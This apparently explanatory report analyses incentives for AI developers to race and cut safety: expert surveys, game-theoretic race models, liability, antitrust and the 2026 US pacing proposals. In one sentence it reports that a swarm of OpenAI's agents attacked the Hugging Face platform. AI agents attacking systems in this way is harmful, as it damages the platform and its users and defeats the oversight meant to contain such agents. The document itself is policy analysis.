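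How much a safety measure would slow developers down seems to be a better guide to whether they keep it than their stated values are. Developers have kept safeguards that they could run alongside a product, and have accepted delays of a month or two. Anthropic gave up its promise when keeping it could have meant pausing indefinitely. This is roughly what one would expect from companies that care about safety but also need to avoid falling far behind. A handful of cases can't establish the pattern, though, and outsiders rarely hear about releases that went ahead after a private argument over testing.

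### What experts think

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*'s warning about the disadvantages of delaying a release comes from more than 100 experts, advised by a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. They reviewed existing evidence and arguments, so the warning is an informed judgement about incentives, not an estimate of how much competition has reduced testing.

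Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries for numerical estimates. They used the Delphi method, surveying the experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the others' answers and anonymous reasons and could change their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed every round.

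The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, but each expert estimated the severity only of those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. One of the risks was competitive dynamics, defined as developers or states rushing out AI systems for strategic or economic advantage and so becoming more likely to release unsafe ones.

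| | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | Chance with practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity of all 24 risks. When experts assumed precautions, its severity fell by more than half, the largest proportional fall of the three. The experts may think competition is relatively easy to deal with. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the precautions vague, so one expert may have imagined better testing and another an international treaty.

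The 16.6% covers any catastrophe that causes more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion or lasting damage to democracy. Its 95% confidence interval, from 12.0% to 21.6%, reflects uncertainty about the experts' average, so the true risk could lie outside it. The figure can't be added to the others, because a race could lead to a catastrophe through a cyberattack or a dangerous capability, and that catastrophe would be counted twice.

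People who study a danger may also rate it more highly than others would. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Many panellists had volunteered or been recommended by colleagues, and 79% were from Europe or North America. When Saeri and colleagues asked the whole panel to pick three top concerns out of the 24, competitive dynamics wasn't among the five most popular choices.

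The survey is also not fully independent of the experiments and games. Han, who worked on both race experiments, is one of its many authors, and Saeri led the session in which the Intelligence Rising facilitators pooled their impressions. Much of this evidence comes from a small community that already took the problem seriously. Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy are valuable partly because the company had to make the decision itself, but it also had an interest in blaming its competitors.

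## What would change the incentives to race and cut safety?

Saeri and colleagues' survey did not settle which precautions would reduce the danger from competition. The race models suggest five things a policy could change: how many developers compete, how much the winner gains, how much of the harm developers pay for, what they know about each other, and how fast they may develop AI. The measures that companies and governments adopted or proposed in 2026 mostly concern knowledge and speed, and do little to reduce the winner's gain or make developers pay for harm.

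### Fewer developers

A merger is the most direct way to reduce the number of rivals. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, splitting the industry's resources among more firms brings AGI sooner and makes it more dangerous, so combining firms should delay AGI and make it safer.

A merger's effect on safety also depends on which firms combine. Suppose the leader is one month ahead of the second developer and eight months ahead of the third, and full precautions take six months. If everyone can see who is ahead and enmity is at its maximum, the leader can take only a sixth of its precautions under Armstrong and colleagues' formula. If it merges with the second developer, its nearest rival is eight months behind, so the merged firm can take them all. If the second and third developers merge instead, the leader is still at most a month ahead, so it is no more careful than before.

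The formula assumes that the leader wants to avoid a disaster and will use its lead to do so. A company without close rivals might use its lead for something else, and customers who disliked its choices would have no alternative. The company would also have great power over everyone else, including its own government. Competition among several developers keeps prices down and lets outsiders compare their safety records. American law also bans anticompetitive mergers, and a merger of American companies would leave Chinese competitors in place.

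A less drastic option is the promise in OpenAI's charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. The promise would remove a competitor when racing is most dangerous. But *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that the charter doesn't define a value-aligned project or what counts as close. Without those definitions, a company that thinks badly of its rivals may never decide that one qualifies.

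### A smaller prize

Developers would also race less if the winner kept less of the prize. Under a windfall clause, a company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profit. In the Tullock contest described earlier, three firms competed for $90 billion. The table shows what happens if the winner has to give up 40% of the prize.

| | Each firm spends | Expected profit of each |
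|---|---|---|
| Winner keeps everything | $20bn | $10bn |
| 40% goes to the three firms in equal shares | $12bn | $18bn |
| 40% goes to the public | $12bn | $6bn |

Both versions reduce spending by the same amount, because they leave the same $54 billion at stake. The firms would gladly agree to share the money among themselves, but a court might well call that a cartel. They would lose money by giving it to the public, so a government would probably have to tax very large profits to make them do it. Neither version affects the military advantage that a government hopes to get from winning.

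### Paying for the harm

In the earlier example, a firm turned down a worthwhile safety measure because it bore only 5% of the harm. It would have needed to bear more than 10% for the measure to be in its interest. Strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was not negligent, would raise that share. It would apply to every developer within the courts' reach, so a careful developer would not lose business to a careless one that avoided paying for the harm it caused.

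Liability works less well for very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Compulsory insurance would partly help. If a developer had to insure itself for $100 billion and had a 1% chance each year of causing a loss that large, the cover would cost at least $1 billion a year. Halving the risk would save it $500 million a year, even before any accident. However, insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and they couldn't pay for one that cost trillions.

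American nuclear power companies must each buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, they all contribute, up to a limit. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety as well as its own.

Courts could also award higher damages for small accidents that could have been large ones. If a type of fault causes harm of 10 in 99 cases out of 100 and harm of 10,000 in the other, the average harm is about 110. A developer worth 500 would expect to pay only about 15, because the large accident would bankrupt it. If courts added 96 to the damages for each small accident, the developer would expect to pay the full 110. Liability for small accidents is also the only kind that can deter a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue. However, it is hard to prove how close a small accident came to being a disaster.

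*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes charging developers for risk in advance. A Pigouvian charge equals the harm that an activity does to others. Developers would share computing power and data through an intermediary, so they wouldn't have to negotiate and check deals directly. Sharing would also speed up AI development, so the intermediary would charge a fee to cover the extra risk of catastrophe. A developer that cheated would lose access to later deals.

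If cooperation were worth $20 billion to the developers and added a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 trillion disaster, the fee would be $10 billion and they would still gain. If the added chance were 3 in 10,000, the fee would be $30 billion and they wouldn't cooperate. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. The fee also applies only to developers that use the intermediary, so a developer that races alone pays nothing for the danger it creates.

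### Sharing technology with a rival that holds back

A leader might instead persuade a rival to leave the race. Stafford and Trager model an agreement between two states in which the one that is behind stops its research in exchange for some of the leader's discoveries.

In the model, the two states add to their knowledge one discovery at a time. One of these discoveries will produce transformative AI, which gives a lasting advantage to the state that reaches it first, but nobody knows which one it is. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. Under the agreement, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard a less advanced one, so the gap between them stays the same.

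The leader gains because it is certain to finish first. The laggard gets technology the leader has already tested, without paying for the research or repeating the leader's mistakes. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

Paying the laggard to stop would not work as well as sharing technology with it. Suppose the laggard is two years behind and the leader offers it $10 billion a year. After five years without research, the laggard is seven years behind and can no longer threaten to win, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and refuses. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If the leader shares technology instead, the laggard is still only two years behind after five years. The leader then has a reason to keep sharing, because the laggard can start racing again if it stops.

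When the stakes are high, the agreement sometimes holds only if the gap between the states is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, both states keep the agreement if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the gap is only one discovery, the laggard would rather try to win. If it is three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that the leader would rather not share. The agreement can survive imperfect monitoring, partly because a large secret project would need hiring and purchases that are hard to hide.

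Stafford and Trager cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Under it, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Alliances with nuclear powers are also part of the reason, and some critics think the civilian assistance spread weapons technology.

AI is a harder case because sharing useful models is difficult without also helping a rival develop dangerous ones. The country that is behind would also have to accept losing the race, which Salib doubts China would do, and the United States would have to loosen its export controls.

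### Agreements that are hard to break

Any agreement between rival states has to survive the temptation to cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much the first state to break one would raise its chance of winning. (The guarantees are features built into AI chips that could check or enforce rules about how people use them.)

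Suppose winning is worth 400 points more to a state than losing, and the extra risk of disaster from a renewed race would lower its payoff by 90 points. If breaking the agreement raised its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, it would gain 40 points and lose 90, so it would comply. If a head start raised its chance to 80%, it would gain 120 points and lose 90, so it would cheat. An inspector who only reports cheating leaves the cheater with all its chips. Chips that blocked forbidden training jobs would reduce the head start, because the state would have to replace or tamper with them first.

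Without an agreement, a leader that wants to pause alone needs to know how long it could stop and still be ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calls this the catch-up time and distinguishes it from the calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. If the lag is six months and the follower moves at two-thirds of the speed the leader did, the leader could stop for nine months. If copying lets the follower go twice as fast as the leader did, the leader could stop for only three.

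Growth in computing power also makes cheating easier to hide. If a forbidden training run takes 10% of a country's computing power today, and that computing power doubles every six months, the same run will take about 0.6% of it in two years.

### Why developers can't simply agree to slow down

Companies in one country don't need a treaty, because their government can set a common rule. Requiring every developer to test for three months before a release removes the advantage of skipping the tests. Developers would still hurry to finish training, though, and unless the rule also covered internal use, they could use the new model in their own research during those three months. A limit on the speed of development would address both problems but is harder to define.

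Without such a law, American companies that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to stop developing a product looks very much like a restriction on output.

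Felstead applies this to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on that model and similar ones. Other developers hear about the failure and pause similar work until they have adequate safeguards. The legal risk depends on what makes the other developers pause.

| What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
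|---|---|
| Public pressure, with no commitment | Low, because there is no agreement |
| A contract between the developers | High, because it restricts output |
| Separate contracts with the same auditor, who tells the others when a model fails | Uncertain, though independent, objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason |
| A law or regulation | None |

Apart from a law, the legally safest method is for each developer to pause independently, but this is also the least likely to last in a race because no developer has any assurance that the others will pause too.

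Courts have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to do less research. When the three firms in the Tullock contest halve their spending, they double their expected profits, and their customers may wait longer for better products. A court can't easily tell whether companies made such an agreement for safety or for profit. State attorneys general and private parties can sue, as well as the federal government. A private plaintiff can win three times its losses, so if customers showed that a joint delay had cost them $1 billion, the companies could owe $3 billion.

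Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests several remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which applies the rule of reason to joint research and can limit damages to actual losses. The act excludes agreements that restrict output. An amendment could allow temporary, reviewable restrictions tied to a specific danger.
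- Congress could exempt the sharing of safety information, as it did for information about cyber threats in 2015.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024.
- Companies could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

Only the amendment would clearly protect a joint pause. An exemption for sharing information wouldn't cover an agreement to stop work, and guidelines or an advance review wouldn't stop a private lawsuit.

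Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks instead. Companies can already cooperate in some ways. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's public models. Felstead thinks they may have left out unreleased models, which matter more for safety, because they feared regulators. On the evidence so far, a narrow exemption for specific dangers seems easier to defend than a general one. A law requiring a pause would make an exemption unnecessary.

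### What changed in 2026

In the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees requested tools for pacing AI development. These tools would let rivals learn more about each other and make it possible to enforce a speed limit set later. The letter itself would not change the prize for winning, the number of rivals or who pays for harm.

In September Amodei proposed both a limit and a means of checking it. He argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, since the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he argued that slowing down for a year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

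The first step of his plan is to put outside evaluators inside companies, much as some banks have supervisors working inside them. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether companies kept their safety promises. This would change what developers know about each other, making it harder to gain a secret lead in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Only the later steps, agreements among companies in democracies and then with authoritarian governments, would limit speed, and those would need other people's consent.

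Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists its four layers as controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, and its supporters call it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and backed a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

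The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Audits could give each company some assurance that its rivals aren't cutting safety. But if a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. The accord doesn't change speed, the prize for winning or the share of harm each company bears. One of the six signatories, Nvidia, sells chips to the others and so profits when they race.

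In November Amodei proposed legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader pacing of frontier AI development. He still opposed a general pause. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own and delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

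A longer wait slows a developer much more, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a developer takes 120 days to build a new model, and each model makes research 1.5 times as fast once the developer can use it. Without a wait, four models in a row take 289 days. If the developer keeps using its older models during the wait, the voluntary 14-day rule adds 14 days to the total, and the legal 75-day version would add 68. The voluntary rule therefore slows Anthropic by about 5%, which may be why it could adopt the rule alone. The legal version would slow every developer by nearly a fifth, and would also make it less valuable to be the first to automate research.

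Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. That is slight evidence that investors will tolerate a short delay, though they may have been reacting to something else. The six weeks is more costly than the 14 days, but Anthropic can decide for itself when to resume.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the legislation has had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats, whose leaders have called for a bill on AI, take control of both houses of Congress in January, but that the White House may oppose one.

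### Do such rules protect the leaders?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). This means companies have shaped the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because safety rules can keep out competitors even when they also improve safety. If complying with them cost $100 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.15% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, while a start-up with revenue of $500 million would spend 20%.

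Cheaper Chinese open-weight models also limit what American frontier developers can charge. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting these models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and good enough (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). A rule that kept the models out of the American market would raise the developers' profits and increase the reward for winning, which could strengthen the incentive to race.

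A speed limit is different because it holds back the company that asks for it. If it applies only to American developers, Chinese companies get more time to catch up and take customers from them. That would be a poor way for Anthropic to protect its profits, unless the government also held the Chinese companies back. Amodei wants tighter chip controls, so the charge of self-interest is more persuasive against that part of his plan. Among American developers, a common limit could help whoever is ahead by giving the others fewer chances to overtake it. But it also slows the leader most, since its models speed up research more than anyone else's.

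Critics have also accused Anthropic of asking for too little. In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would have let the government block a model only if it proved in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called imprecise. By December, Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* described the company's approach as "a federal floor, not a ceiling", which would leave states free to be stricter.

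A rule can be good or bad whatever a company's motives for supporting it. Karpf thinks Amodei should not be the one to set the pace, but agrees with him that the commercial race is dangerous and that regulation can change companies' incentives. Amodei says that large technology companies shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves. It is easier to tell whom a law protects from its details than from a company's motives. A law would do a great deal to shield Anthropic from cheaper rivals if it required every developer to buy an expensive audit, whatever its models could do. It would do little if it exempted developers far from the frontier, let the government choose the evaluators and treated equally capable models alike.
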